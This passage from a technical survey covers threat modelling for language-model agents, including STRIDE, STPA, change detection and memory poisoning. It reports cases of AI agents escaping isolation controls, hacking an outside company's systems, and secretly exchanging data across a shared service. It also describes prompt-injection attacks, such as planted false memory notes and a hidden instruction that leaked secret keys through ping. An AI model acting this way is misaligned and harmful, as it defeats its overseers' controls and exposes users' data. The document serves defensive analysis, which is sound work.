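Providers also change their services after release. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses the term "silent updates" for changes that materially affect what users experience without public disclosure. A provider can retrain or compress the model, or leave it unchanged and edit a hidden system prompt, adjust a safety classifier or send some requests to a different model. None of these changes adds an arrow to the mail assistant's diagram.

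A company can partly protect itself by requesting a dated version of a model, because a general name may refer to a different model next month. DeepSeek, for instance, has used the name deepseek-chat since May 2024 but has replaced the model behind it several times. All nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined have dated or numbered versions. Five document a version that customers can pin, and only two publish which dated version each general name currently refers to. None publishes enough for an outsider to verify that the model it serves is the one in its safety report. These findings come from one person's reading of public documents, so they measure disclosure and do not show how often models change.

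*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models behind APIs change. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints, which are addresses where a provider serves a particular model, and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. These probabilities fluctuate a little between identical requests, so the researchers looked for sudden, large shifts. They found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. At that average rate, a team that repeated its threat modelling only every 18 months, as Osterman's did, would usually have missed at least one change.

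Providers varied widely around this average. The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no changes, and 34 of the 37 changes were to models whose weights anyone can download. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two said it makes changes regularly.

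Monitoring of this kind costs only about 14 cents per endpoint per year at the prices of one OpenAI model. It works only if the provider reveals token probabilities. Of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through a large gateway, 23% did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes an alternative that needs only the model's output. This method searches for inputs on which the model is on the border between different outputs, because even a tiny change to the model can then considerably alter how often it gives each one.

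An alarm shows only that something has changed, so the team then has to repeat its attack tests. It should also repeat them after an announced improvement. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) discusses earlier research on "negative flips", in which a new version does better on average but worse on particular tasks. For example, a model that writes better summaries might follow instructions in white text more often. The provider's terms can hinder such tests. In six of nine cases, Abraham and Bucknall found clauses that restrict benchmarking or forbid some competitive uses in ways that may discourage outside evaluation.

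### A message stored on day 1 and used on day 30

The mail assistant's behaviour can also change while the model stays the same, because the program loads notes from memory into the context. Suppose that on day 1 the supplier hides a new sentence in a message about delivery dates, claiming that the employee wants a copy of every contract sent to a certain address for filing. The address belongs to the supplier. When the employee asks for a summary of the mail, the model returns the summary along with a request to save this preference as a note, and the program writes the note to memory by flow 7.

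Nothing more happens until day 30, when the employee asks the assistant to send a contract to a customer. The program loads the note through flow 8 and adds it to the context. The model treats the note as the employee's wish, so a second copy of the contract leaves through flows 9 and 10.

The diagram is correct on both days. Tampering with the memory is one of the 61 candidate threats, but a team would normally check whether someone without permission can write to the store. Here the assistant program wrote the note, as its developers intended. A filter on incoming mail cannot help on day 30, because the supplier's message is no longer in the context. An integrity label would still mark the note as untrusted if the program stores labels with notes.

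*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, describes the delay with two equations. Let Mₜ be the contents of memory after session t, where a session is one task. Then

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ) and cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here τₜ is the record of session t, and U is how the program updates its memory. The request in session t is xₜ, and ρ selects the notes cₜ that the program loads for it. Each state of the memory builds on the one before, so text that an attacker inserts once can affect any later session. A test that starts with an empty memory therefore covers only one of the many states in which employees will use the assistant.

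In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured separately whether an assistant stores a false memory from a document, loads it in a later conversation, and then acts on it. GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8% of the false memories, and Kimi-K2.6, an open model, up to 95%. In the 200 test cases that concerned actions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15. Once an assistant had loaded a false memory, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of evaluations, depending on the model.

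In some products, a separate program decides what the assistant remembers. Against this design, the whole attack changed the conversation as intended in 41% to 74% of tests and led to the intended action in up to 66%. These rates are for requests related to the false memory, and the researchers had optimised the attack text by automated search. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports a similar average success rate of about 50% across two agents, and observes that agents retrieve stored entries without checking where they came from.

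A stored note also gives the attacker many attempts from a single message. If the note misleads the assistant in 5% of relevant requests, and the requests are independent, there is a 79% chance that it does so at least once in 30 requests. Blocking the supplier on day 2 would not lower that chance.

Data-flow diagrams have never shown what a data store contains, so nobody redraws one when a customer database gets new entries. A new customer's address does not normally change how the database program treats other customers. But a note in the assistant's memory can change how the assistant treats every later request, much as a settings file can. The team can mark the memory as a store whose contents affect the model's behaviour, and then ask who can influence those contents, including people who cannot write to the store themselves.

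### Flows that appear at run time

In the memory attack, all the data moved along arrows the team had drawn. Agents with more tools can also move data in ways no one anticipated. In ordinary software, a programmer decides which component calls which, and a reviewer can find the call in the code. An agent's code may contain only a general instruction to run whichever tool the model selects. As *ACaM* (2026) describes, the model chooses the tools, their order and their arguments while the agent runs, and may choose differently next time.

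Suppose the company gives the mail assistant one tool that opens files and another that sends calendar invitations. An employee asks it to arrange a meeting with a customer about the new price list. The assistant opens the price list to see what the meeting is about and pastes the internal discount rules into the invitation. Both tools worked correctly and no one attacked the system, but the team's diagram has no flow from the file store to the customer.

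Microsoft advises teams to model an AI system as it operates rather than as the design documents simplify it, which includes knowing every tool it can call. For an agent, the cautious approach is to draw every flow its permissions allow, even if no one expects it to occur.

The number of candidate threats depends on how the team draws the tools. If each tool is a process with one flow to the assistant program and one flow back, it adds 12 threats, so ten tools add 120 and fifty add 600. This diagram stays readable, but it does not show which combinations of tools are dangerous, because every path between two tools goes through the assistant program and the model. Drawing an arrow from each tool to every other tool would show the combinations. Ten tools would need 90 arrows, which add another 270 threats. Fifty would need 2,450 arrows, which add another 7,350 threats, too many for a team to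 review by hand.

Software can search such a large graph for the paths that matter. *AgentFlow* (2026) analyses an agent program's source code to build a graph of its agents, prompts, models, tools, memory and control policies, and of how information could pass between them. Before an agent is deployed, *ACaM* checks its tools for chains that carry untrusted data out of the system even though each tool is harmless by itself. It also looks for dangerous abilities that a tool's description does not mention, which a team would leave out if it drew its diagram from the descriptions.

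Both tools find possible paths, many of which will never occur. That is acceptable because threat models have always included candidate threats that turn out not to matter. It becomes a problem with a very capable agent, which has possible paths from almost everything to almost everything else. The most useful result may then be a decision to remove some of the agent's tools.

A map of permissions also omits flows that an agent creates by getting around controls. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that models in a July 2026 security evaluation got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the research organisation METR, found that about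 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared internal service.

The agents could already use the shared service, so a map of permissions would have shown a possible path between them, but not the connections they opened by exploiting flaws. Isolation is a claim that certain flows do not exist, and the STRIDE table has entries only for elements that exist. A team that depends on isolation should therefore list the forbidden flows next to the diagram and test whether the system prevents them.

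### Which changes automatic threat modelling can detect

One way to keep a threat model up to date is to redo the analysis whenever the system changes. Leath and Huang describe TITO, a tool that scans a company's source code and produces a threat model with STRIDE and MAESTRO categories. TITO can run on every proposed code change, compare the result with the previous threat model and show the developer only the threats that the change introduces. It can also block the change if a threat is severe enough.

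Given an example agent with five tools, TITO found 24 assets and 169 data flows between them in about three seconds, and reported nine threats and 204 recommended defences. The STRIDE table lists three types of threat for each data flow, so the flows alone would have 507 candidate threats, and the tool must group or discard nearly all of them. Showing only new threats also matters for deciding which changes to block. Leath and Huang write that every agent with tools has critical findings, so a rule that blocked changes whenever a critical threat existed would block every change to such an agent.

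Leath and Huang expect these comparisons to tell developers whether an edited system prompt makes prompt injection more likely. Litvak's results on phishing make that doubtful, since the same instruction improved one model's performance and worsened another's. A scan of the code can show that someone edited the prompt, but the team has to run the model to learn the effect. Leath and Huang accept a similar limit elsewhere, describing an agent's trust boundaries as dependent on the model's behaviour at run time. TITO analyses only the lowest three of MAESTRO's seven layers in depth, and they plan to add information from running systems. They also report, without giving figures, that developers add more checks after seeing the comparisons.

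*ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) proposes a tool that would use that information from the start. A language model would write the threat model from design documents, earlier threat models and monitoring data once the application is running. When someone adds a component, the tool would generate a new threat model for the team to review at its next session.

So far this is mostly a plan. In one early trial, the researchers asked ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo for a threat model of a simple application, and it responded with a choice of scope and framework. They note that there is no agreed way to measure the quality of a threat model, and they intend to develop such measures first. As with *ASTRIDE*, two runs on the same system may give different lists of threats, so a new entry does not necessarily mean a new threat.

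What a team can detect depends mostly on where it looks:

| Change | Scan of each code change | Monitoring of the running assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A developer adds a tool | Yes | Yes, once the assistant uses it |
| A developer edits the system prompt | The edit, but not its effect | The effect, if the team repeats its attack tests |
| The company retrains the model on newer mail | Only if code or settings also change | Yes, if the team tests each new model |
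| The provider replaces the model under the same name | No | Often, but not what changed |
| A supplier's message leads to a false note in memory | No | Only if the program records where notes come from |
| Agents exchange data through a shared service | Only if the code reveals the path | Only if someone watches the service |

Scanning code is a good way to keep the diagram accurate, because new tools and connections are usually added in code. However often it runs, though, a scan misses most changes in the model's behaviour, because they come from data or from the model's provider.

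### Events that reopen a threat

The fifth commitment mostly holds for the diagram but fails for the decisions a team bases on it. A diagram of the mail assistant can stay accurate until someone changes the design, as long as it includes the memory, any training data the company controls and every flow the permissions allow. It can still miss flows an attacker opens through a flaw, as diagrams of ordinary software always could.

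A threat to the language model cannot be closed permanently in Osterman's sense, because the model's behaviour may change the next day. The team therefore has to record which events would reopen it, such as a new model version, an edited system prompt, another training run or a monitoring alarm. Memory changes too often to reopen the threat each time, so it needs a standing rule about which notes may influence which actions. These additions apply only to learned components, so the method keeps its structure.

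A company that rents its model may never learn that the provider has changed it, which is the most important event on the company's list. If the provider does not let customers stay on a fixed version, the company should rely mainly on defences that work with any model, such as ordinary code that prevents a contract from being sent without the employee's approval.

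## Whether anyone can tell that threats have been missed

A team that has worked through all 61 look-ups for the mail assistant still can't be sure it has found every threat. Mbaka and Tuma observe that threat analysis has no definition of "done". Practitioners often go back over the same material to convince themselves they haven't missed anything.

### Coverage needs a reference list

A false negative is a real threat that the analysis missed, and an analysis is complete if it has no false negatives. Coverage, which many studies call recall, is a fraction:

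coverage = threats on a reference list that the analysis found / all threats on that list

Precision is the share of reported threats that are real, and a reviewer can measure it by examining each reported threat. Coverage is the share of real threats that were reported. It is harder to measure because the total number of real threats includes those nobody reported, so that total has to come from another source, such as a catalogue, an expert's analysis or a set of known flaws.

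Measured coverage depends heavily on the list of threats used to calculate it. A team that finds nine of the ten threats on a list has 90% coverage. If the system has 30 threats, including those ten, and the team found none of the others, it has found only 30% of them.

### Missed threats in ordinary software

The best-known measurements of STRIDE come from *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (2015). Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen observed 57 final-year master's students in computer science over three runs of the same course. The students worked in teams, mostly of four, and applied STRIDE to a newspaper publisher's online distribution system. They had the STRIDE table, a published catalogue of 12 threat trees and more training than most practitioners at Microsoft.

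In the first two years the system had no security mechanisms. In the third year the teams added login and access controls before analysing the system.

| | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 4 |
| Average size of the diagram, in elements | 14 | 47 |
| Average working hours per team | 25 | 74 |
| Correct threats per hour | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Precision | 81% | 76% |
| Recall | 36% | 31% |

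The rate of 1.8 threats per hour excludes the time the students spent writing up the threats, and falls to 0.9 when that time is included. Most of what the teams reported was correct, but they missed about two thirds of the threats that applied.

The teams' results ranged from 53 threats found and two missed to eight found and 52 missed. Teams that spent more hours did not find more threats. Average recall in the first two years would have been 29% without the best team, which had also chosen the smallest part of the system to analyse. The students in those two years typically rated none of the steps as hard, and Scandariato and colleagues had the impression that the students did not realise how much they had missed.

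The researchers decided which branches of the threat trees applied to the system and counted a false negative for each of those branches that a team did not mention. The students had the same trees, so every threat counted as missed was in their reference material, and gaps in the trees cannot explain the low recall.

The study counted a reported threat as correct only if it matched a branch of a tree, so it would have marked a real attack outside the catalogue as wrong. It therefore measures how thoroughly beginners apply STRIDE's list and provides no evidence about how complete the list is.

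This weakness predates language models. The students seemed overwhelmed by the number of threats in the largest trees, and for denial of service, whose tree has 20 branches, they missed almost three times as many threats as they found. This is a reason for caution about extensions that mainly add entries, since a longer list could make such omissions more common.

Professionals might do better than students. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) reports similar values for STRIDE per element, but warns that the conditions were too different for a direct comparison.

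An incomplete analysis can still be worth the effort. Before using STRIDE, the four third-year teams had to write authentication requirements, and all of them assumed that some form of authentication already existed. Afterwards they required passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire and monitoring of suspicious logins. This observation is preliminary because there were only four teams and no control group, and some of the improvement may have come from looking at the system a second time.

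### Whether a diagram helps people judge threats

Once a team has a list of threats, it has to decide which ones are real. A false negative at this step is a real threat that somebody rejects. Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, gave 98 students in two countries a list of real and invented threats. When the students also had a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which parts of a system exchange messages, having a data-flow diagram made no significant difference to how well they judged the threats. Even so, they considered data-flow diagrams more useful when they also had a sequence diagram.

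This result shows that people's confidence in a diagram is poor evidence of how much it helps them. Data-flow diagrams may still be useful, because the sequence diagram may already have given the students the information they needed, and judging a threat is a different task from finding one.

A smaller experiment had a more favourable result. In *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis* (Schneider et al., 2024), 24 participants gave 41% more correct answers to security questions about an application when they also had a data-flow diagram. The diagram's parts were linked to the source code, and participants who said they had used the links gave better evidence for their answers, so the links may account for some of the improvement. The links would help less with a language model. In the mail assistant's diagram, the model's link leads to the line of code that calls it, and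 no further code explains what the model will do with a message.

### Three AI methods and one mail-processing system

None of these experiments involved a learned component. In July 2026, *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, by Nicolás Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, compared three methods for AI systems on a real product.

The researchers searched the academic literature in June 2025 and found 337 candidate papers. Screening titles and abstracts narrowed these to 137, and reading the full texts narrowed them to eight. They wanted methods designed for generative AI and already tried in a case study. Only two qualified, so they relaxed the second requirement to admit a third. *ASTRIDE* and PHANTOM-B appeared too late to be considered.

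- **The AI-as-a-Service framework** sorts a system's assets into data, model, environment and process, and lists STRIDE threats for each group.
- **ADMIn** starts from known attacks on training data, models and inputs.
- **ThreatFinderAI** is the tool that looks up the assets in a drawing in several threat catalogues.

The product belongs to a small or medium-sized company. It reads customers' e-mails and their PDF attachments and produces market reports tailored to each customer. Its diagram has 46 elements: ten processes, seven data stores, 27 data flows and two external entities. The researchers applied the methods to the four processes that use generative AI and to the flows into and out of them. They then compared the results with OWASP's ten main risks for applications built on language models.

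| OWASP risk | AI-as-a-Service framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Missed | Found | Found |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | Found | Found | Found |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Poisoning of data or model | Found | Found | Found |
| Improper handling of output | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Excessive agency | Missed | Missed | Missed |
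| Leak of the system prompt | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Weaknesses in vectors and embeddings | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Misinformation | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Unbounded consumption | Found | Found | Found |

The AI-as-a-Service framework covered three of the nine risks that applied, and the other two methods covered four each. All three methods identified that attackers could overload the processes that read PDFs and write reports, a risk OWASP calls unbounded consumption.

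Two of the five risks that every method missed matter a great deal for the mail assistant. "Excessive agency" means that a model may do more than is safe, and "improper handling of output" means that a program acts on the model's output without checking it. In the white-text attack, the harm occurs because the assistant program sends whatever reply the model requests. A team using ADMIn or ThreatFinderAI would learn that the supplier's message could contain an instruction, but on this evidence the team might not be led to ask what that instruction could make the assistant do.

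The scores also depend on how the researchers matched threats to OWASP's headings. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues gave no credit when a match was unclear, so a method may sometimes have described a "missed" risk in other words. They were more generous with poisoning, which they took to include manipulated data entering the product's workflow. The AI-as-a-Service framework therefore got credit for poisoning on the flow that carries e-mail attachments. But a manipulated attachment is very close to an indirect prompt injection, which the same framework was scored as missing.

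The researchers did not apply plain STRIDE to the product, so the study does not show whether any of the three methods is better than it. They also did not score false alarms. Because they tested the methods on only one product, a method that happens to suit that product will look better than it is.

Seven members of the company's development team then rated the methods. They gave ThreatFinderAI the highest marks on all seven aspects, including effort, and rated all the methods lowest on threats that involve people as well as technology. One developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". However, the developers had only read a report about the methods, so their marks for effort are guesses. The report also listed how many of OWASP's risks each method had covered, which may have influenced their marks for finding threats.

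### Plain STRIDE on a healthcare system

*Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Jaal and Bahsi, 2025) comes closer to testing the original method. It examines a hypothetical hospital that collects readings from patients' sensors at home and trains its own models to support medical decisions. Bahsi also worked on the attack-tree studies of a healthcare assistant.

Jaal and Bahsi kept STRIDE's six categories and four element types, and drew the training process in detail. The machine-learning part of their diagram has four processes, nine data flows and one data store, which holds the finished models. They rejected some earlier researchers' choice to draw the model as an external entity, because that leaves out threats.

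For these parts they found 18 threats, ten conventional and eight specific to machine learning. The table can lead to both kinds for the flow that carries patient data to the model. Information disclosure is a conventional threat here, since an intruder might read the data in transit. Tampering leads to a machine-learning attack in which someone alters the data slightly so that the model gives a wrong prediction.

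It is hard to say how much of this success is due to STRIDE. Jaal and Bahsi used published taxonomies of attacks on machine learning alongside the table, so they already knew what tampering with a model's input can achieve. The case shows that an analyst who knows of such attacks can fit them into the six categories.

Nobody had a list of the system's real threats to check the results against, so Jaal and Bahsi asked four experts from their own professional networks to review the 18 threats identified. The experts agreed that these were relevant but named some omissions. One said the list lacked privilege escalation, human error, rogue employees and physical attacks. Another named insider threats, and a third named backdoors. Jaal and Bahsi replied that the omitted threats are not specific to machine learning, though they accepted that some could also affect the machine-learning parts.

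The experts' answers overlap only where one mentions rogue employees and another mentions insiders. If reviewers mostly name different omissions, a fifth would probably have named new ones.

### Scoring a method against its own sources

If someone builds a threat modelling method from a public list of attacks and then tests whether it finds the attacks on that list, the method will do well even if the list omits half of what can go wrong. The test is a useful check that the method finds the attacks it was built from, but it is not evidence that the method is complete.

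Few studies are that circular, but many are partly circular. ThreatFinderAI uses OWASP's AI Exchange as a source, and Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues scored it against another OWASP list. ThreatFinderAI still missed five of the nine risks, so the circularity can't explain the main result, but it could explain part of ThreatFinderAI's advantage over the AI-as-a-Service framework. That framework also covers attackers who copy a model by querying it repeatedly, a threat that has no heading of its own among OWASP's ten.

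Another example is *ThreatModeling-LLM* (2024), which describes a system for banks. Its developers produced 50 sample threat models with Microsoft's threat modelling tool, checked them by hand and treated them as the correct answers. If the tool and the checkers both missed a threat, a language model that also misses it will appear to be right.

Researchers can reduce this problem by scoring methods against real flaws. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) uses two programs that were deliberately made insecure for training purposes. The larger one, a banking application called VulnBank, has 63 known vulnerabilities, ten of them in an AI customer service feature. The paper compares Microsoft's tool, which applies STRIDE to a diagram, with ThreMoLIA, the researchers' own tool based on a language model.

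Microsoft's tool covered 35 of the 63 vulnerabilities and none of the ten in the AI feature. This is the clearest evidence so far that standard STRIDE tooling misses threats to language models. But 18 of the tool's 28 misses were elsewhere in the application and had nothing to do with AI. A human analyst with the same diagram might have thought of some of the vulnerabilities it missed.

ThreMoLIA covered 46 vulnerabilities when it had only the diagram, and 58, including all ten in the AI feature, when the researchers combined two runs that used additional documents. The comparison favours ThreMoLIA because its developers ran the trial, Microsoft's tool did not get the additional documents, and the score ignores false alarms. Adamov and colleagues argue that a threat without a matching flaw can still be valid, because there is no upper limit to the number of valid threats. That is reasonable,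 but it lets a tool improve its score just by reporting more threats.

Some circularity also remains. ThreMoLIA consults OWASP's lists, and whoever planted the flaws in VulnBank presumably chose well-known kinds.

### Estimating the total from two teams

A calculation called capture-recapture can estimate how many threats two teams have missed. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then check how many fish in a second catch have marks.

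Suppose two teams analyse the mail assistant separately. The first finds 20 threats and the second finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second team found half of the first team's threats. If it found half of all the threats too, its 15 threats are half of the total:

estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the teams found 25 different threats, which leaves an estimated five or so unfound. Even if the method's assumptions hold, chance makes this estimate uncertain, and the same numbers are consistent with a total of up to about 36 threats.

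The main assumption is that the second team is no more likely to find a threat the first team found than one the first team missed. This fails if both teams used the same checklist. Suppose the system has 60 threats, 30 of them on the checklist, and neither team finds any that aren't on it. The first team finds 20 and the second finds 15. If each picks independently from the checklist, they will share about 10. The estimate is again 30, but that is the number of threats on the checklist. Together the teams have found about 25 threats, so they have missed about 35, not the five the estimate implies.

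The estimate is also too low if some threats are obvious and others obscure, because both teams will find the obvious ones. It is too high if the teams concentrate on different parts of the system. A reviewer also has to decide whether two descriptions refer to the same threat, and if the reviewer recognises only eight of the ten shared threats, the estimate rises to about 38.

The VulnBank results allow a rough check, because the total is known to be 63 vulnerabilities. In its two runs with additional documents, ThreMoLIA covered 54 and 52 of them, with 48 in common. Together the runs covered 58 and missed five. Capture-recapture estimates the total from the overlap as 54 × 52 / 48, or about 58.5, which wrongly suggests that the runs missed almost nothing. Both runs used the same language model and the same threat catalogues, so they probably tended to miss the same vulnerabilities.

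A team can still learn from the calculation. If two groups with different backgrounds and lists find mostly different threats, many more probably remain unfound. If they find mostly the same threats, the analysis may be nearly complete, or the groups may be less different than they seem.

### A fair trial against plain STRIDE

Researchers have compared versions of STRIDE in controlled experiments. Mbaka and Tuma describe one that compared STRIDE per element with STRIDE per interaction, which looks only at data flows that cross a trust boundary. Teams that worked per interaction did better, but the differences in productivity and precision were not significant. A similar experiment could test whether an extension, such as integrity labels on the diagram, finds threats that plain STRIDE misses.

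Both groups would need the same diagram, hours and introduction to attacks on language models. Otherwise the group with labels might do better only because it had heard about prompt injection. A third group could use plain STRIDE with PHANTOM-B, which would show whether labels add anything to a short list of known threats.

The reference list should come from people who had no part in developing either method. They could attack a working copy of the system and record which attacks succeed, repeating each attack on the language model many times. When a team reports a threat that is not on the list, the same people would try it and add it if it works, so that teams are not penalised for real discoveries. Judges should not know which method produced each report.

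The trial should score threats to ordinary parts separately from threats to the model. Teams have limited time, so an extension might help them find prompt injection while causing them to overlook a weak password check. The researchers should also count false alarms and include a system without learned components, for which the extension should make no difference. They could include an unpublished attack to test whether a method can find attacks that nobody has listed yet.

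Such a trial would have to be large. In the study by Scandariato and colleagues, the standard deviation of recall between teams was 25 percentage points. If that is typical, researchers would need about 25 teams per method for an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference. With four people per team, comparing two methods would take 200 participants. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about four times as many.

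## What a new method would have to represent

Each commitment that failed in part has left the team with something extra to write down about the language model. If the team collected these notes in one record for each learned component, the record would need six fields:

- **Whose instructions each input may carry.** The diagram has no line inside the context.
- **The most the component may do.** The element's type doesn't show which actions a stranger's text could trigger.
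- **Measured behaviour under attack, with the test conditions.** A team that relies on the model's own resistance has to know how often attacks succeed.
- **The version and configuration.** Test results may not carry over to another model or system prompt.
- **Changes that void the record.** The model can change while the diagram stays the same.
- **Harms that need no attacker.** STRIDE's six categories don't cover wrong output that violates no security property.

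### A record for the mail assistant's model

The values below are invented for illustration. In this example, the company bought a finished assistant with a single model and added one defence, ordinary code that holds any reply with an attachment until the employee approves it.

| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Whose instructions each input may carry | Standing instructions: the company's. Typed request: the employee's. Mail, pasted text and notes based on either: nobody's |
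| Most it may do | Read the whole mailbox, save a note, send a reply to any address. Attachments wait for approval. Worst case: a stranger receives the text of any message |
| Measured behaviour under attack | 400 injections in mail, five runs each. 22 worked at least once, and 3% of all runs led to an unwanted reply (95% interval about 2% to 4%). Testers knew the system prompt and had two days to adapt their attacks |
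| Version and configuration | Model version of 15 August 2026, system prompt no. 12, low randomness, memory empty at the start of each test |
| Changes that void the record | New model version, edited system prompt, new tool, different randomness setting, monitoring alarm, or 90 days since the test |
| Harms that need no attacker | Invented promises to customers (4 in 500 sampled replies), confidential files sent because of a literal reading, wrong dates passed on |

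Writing down the worst case exposes a gap in the defence of the company's contracts, because the code checks only attachments and the model can paste a contract's text into the body of a reply. The 3% also doesn't cover false notes, because every test began with an empty memory.

The record resembles the contracts that Larsen and Moghaddam attach to learned components in RAD-AI, but it also includes the model's permissions and results from attacks.

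### Which fields fit on the diagram

The version and configuration are facts about one element, so the team can write them next to it.

The list of actions fits too, but compiling it takes care because a tool's name may not reveal everything the tool can do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, describes two examples. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, required approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for "ping", which checks whether another computer is reachable. An instruction hidden in a code file made the assistant read secret keys and include them in the address it pinged. Looking up that address delivered the keys to the attacker's server. In ChatGPT's Mac app, displaying an image could leak the user's conversation, because the image's web address could contain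 it. A team that lists "ping a computer" or "show an image" among a model's actions should therefore add "send data to anyone".

An analyst can easily annotate an input with whose instructions it may carry if the answer is the same for every request. But when an employee asks the assistant to follow a supplier's packing instructions, the employee gives that one message some authority for that task only. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* contrasts agents with Android apps. An app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can choose the permissions in advance, whereas users give an agent new tasks in ordinary language. The data flow would therefore need a rule such as "a supplier's message may set the packaging in an order that the employee requested", and someone would have to turn that rule into code.

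The team can also write an attack success rate on the diagram, but the rate applies to a route rather than an element. The 3% is for text that enters through flow 1 and causes a reply through flow 9. A false note in memory takes a different route and has its own rate. Attack–defence trees can record a rate for each step, but the rates have to come from tests.

A diagram can list the changes that void the record but can't detect them, so the list is useful only if the team connects it to the places where changes happen. For example, a rule in the code repository could reopen the threat whenever someone edits the system prompt.

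Harms that need no attacker are the hardest to represent. The team can write a question about wrong output next to each action, but to answer it they need to know what the company owes its customers and who may see a price list, which a data-flow diagram doesn't show.

### Starting from losses with STPA

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts with what people stand to lose. It comes from safety engineering, where analysts use it for aircraft and self-driving cars, among other things. Its premise is that many accidents happen even though every part works as designed, because nobody adequately controlled how the parts interact. The *STPA Handbook*, by Nancy Leveson and John Thomas (2018), divides the analysis into four steps:

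1. State the losses to prevent, the hazards (states of the system that lead to a loss under the worst conditions) and the constraints that rule out those hazards.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows what each controller acts on and what feedback it receives.
3. For each control action, work out how it could lead to a hazard.
4. Describe scenarios that would explain each unsafe control action.

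Leveson and Thomas count leaks of sensitive information as losses and say that steps 2 and 3 are the same for security as for safety.

Suppose the mail assistant's owner wants to avoid losing confidential information. The hazard is that a confidential document goes to someone outside the company who isn't allowed to read it. In the control structure, the employee directs the model, the model directs the assistant program, and the program directs the mail server. Messages, notes and search results come back to the model as feedback.

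One of the model's control actions is to send a reply. STPA distinguishes four ways in which an action can be unsafe:

- **Missing:** the supplier never gets the confirmation the employee asked for.
- **Wrong:** the reply to the supplier contains the contract.
- **At the wrong time or in the wrong order:** the assistant accepts an offer before the employee has approved the price.
- **Stopped too soon or continued too long:** the assistant keeps sending holiday replies after the employee is back.

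The analyst then looks for explanations of each one. An article published by USENIX, an association for computing professionals, describes how Google's reliability engineers use STPA on software, and gives four kinds of scenario to consider. For the reply with the contract, they might be:

| Kind of scenario | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller behaves incorrectly | The employee writes "send the supplier the paperwork", meaning the delivery note, and the model includes the contract |
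| The controller gets wrong feedback or none | White text in a message makes the model treat the supplier's wish as the employee's |
| An action never arrives | The employee cancels the reply, but the cancellation does not reach the program |
| The controlled process behaves incorrectly | The program attaches the wrong file |

An analyst who starts from a single unsafe action can trace it to an attack, a misunderstanding, a lost message or an ordinary bug. With STRIDE, the analyst would have to find these causes separately at different elements, and might not consider the misunderstanding at all.

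In Google's main example, a program acted on wrong feedback. The program lowers a service's allowance of computing resources when the service consistently uses less than its share. In 2021 it received a usage figure for a critical service that was far too low, and it cut the service's allowance as designed. The engineers had paid close attention to the program's calculations but less to where its figures came from. They report the same imbalance in other systems. In the mail assistant, incoming mail is feedback, so an analyst using STPA would examine the path the white text takes.

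Google had also delayed the reduction by several weeks so that someone could intervene, but the software never notified anyone. The system was in a hazardous state throughout that time, before any loss occurred. Treating the hazardous state separately from the loss is useful for attacks on memory. If the supplier plants a false note on day 1 and the assistant acts on it on day 30, the company has 29 days to find it.

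STPA doesn't supply every field of the record. *RL-STPA* (2026) describes STPA as a worst-case analysis, so it gives no attack success rate. The paper adds that STPA's steps have to be reinterpreted when the controller is a trained neural network. An analyst still has to know, or imagine, that a sentence in a message can act as false feedback.

### STPA applied to language-model agents

The closest published case to the mail assistant is a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send e-mail. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent, which has not been attacked and whose tools all work, reschedules the meeting and reveals the reason in its e-mail to the user's colleagues.

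Doshi and colleagues start from what each person affected by the calendar could lose. The user could lose privacy, and the other participants could learn of a change too late. From these losses they derive two rules precise enough for software to enforce. An e-mail must not contain anything its recipient isn't allowed to see, and after every change to an event the agent must send one e-mail to each participant. Information-flow labels can express the first rule but not the second, because the second requires an action instead of forbidding one.

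The researchers checked the rules with Alloy, a program that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With them, it found no violations, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. The check covered only a mathematical description of the agent, because the software to enforce the rules on a running agent did not exist yet. The result also depends on correct labels, which the researchers want the tools' providers to supply.

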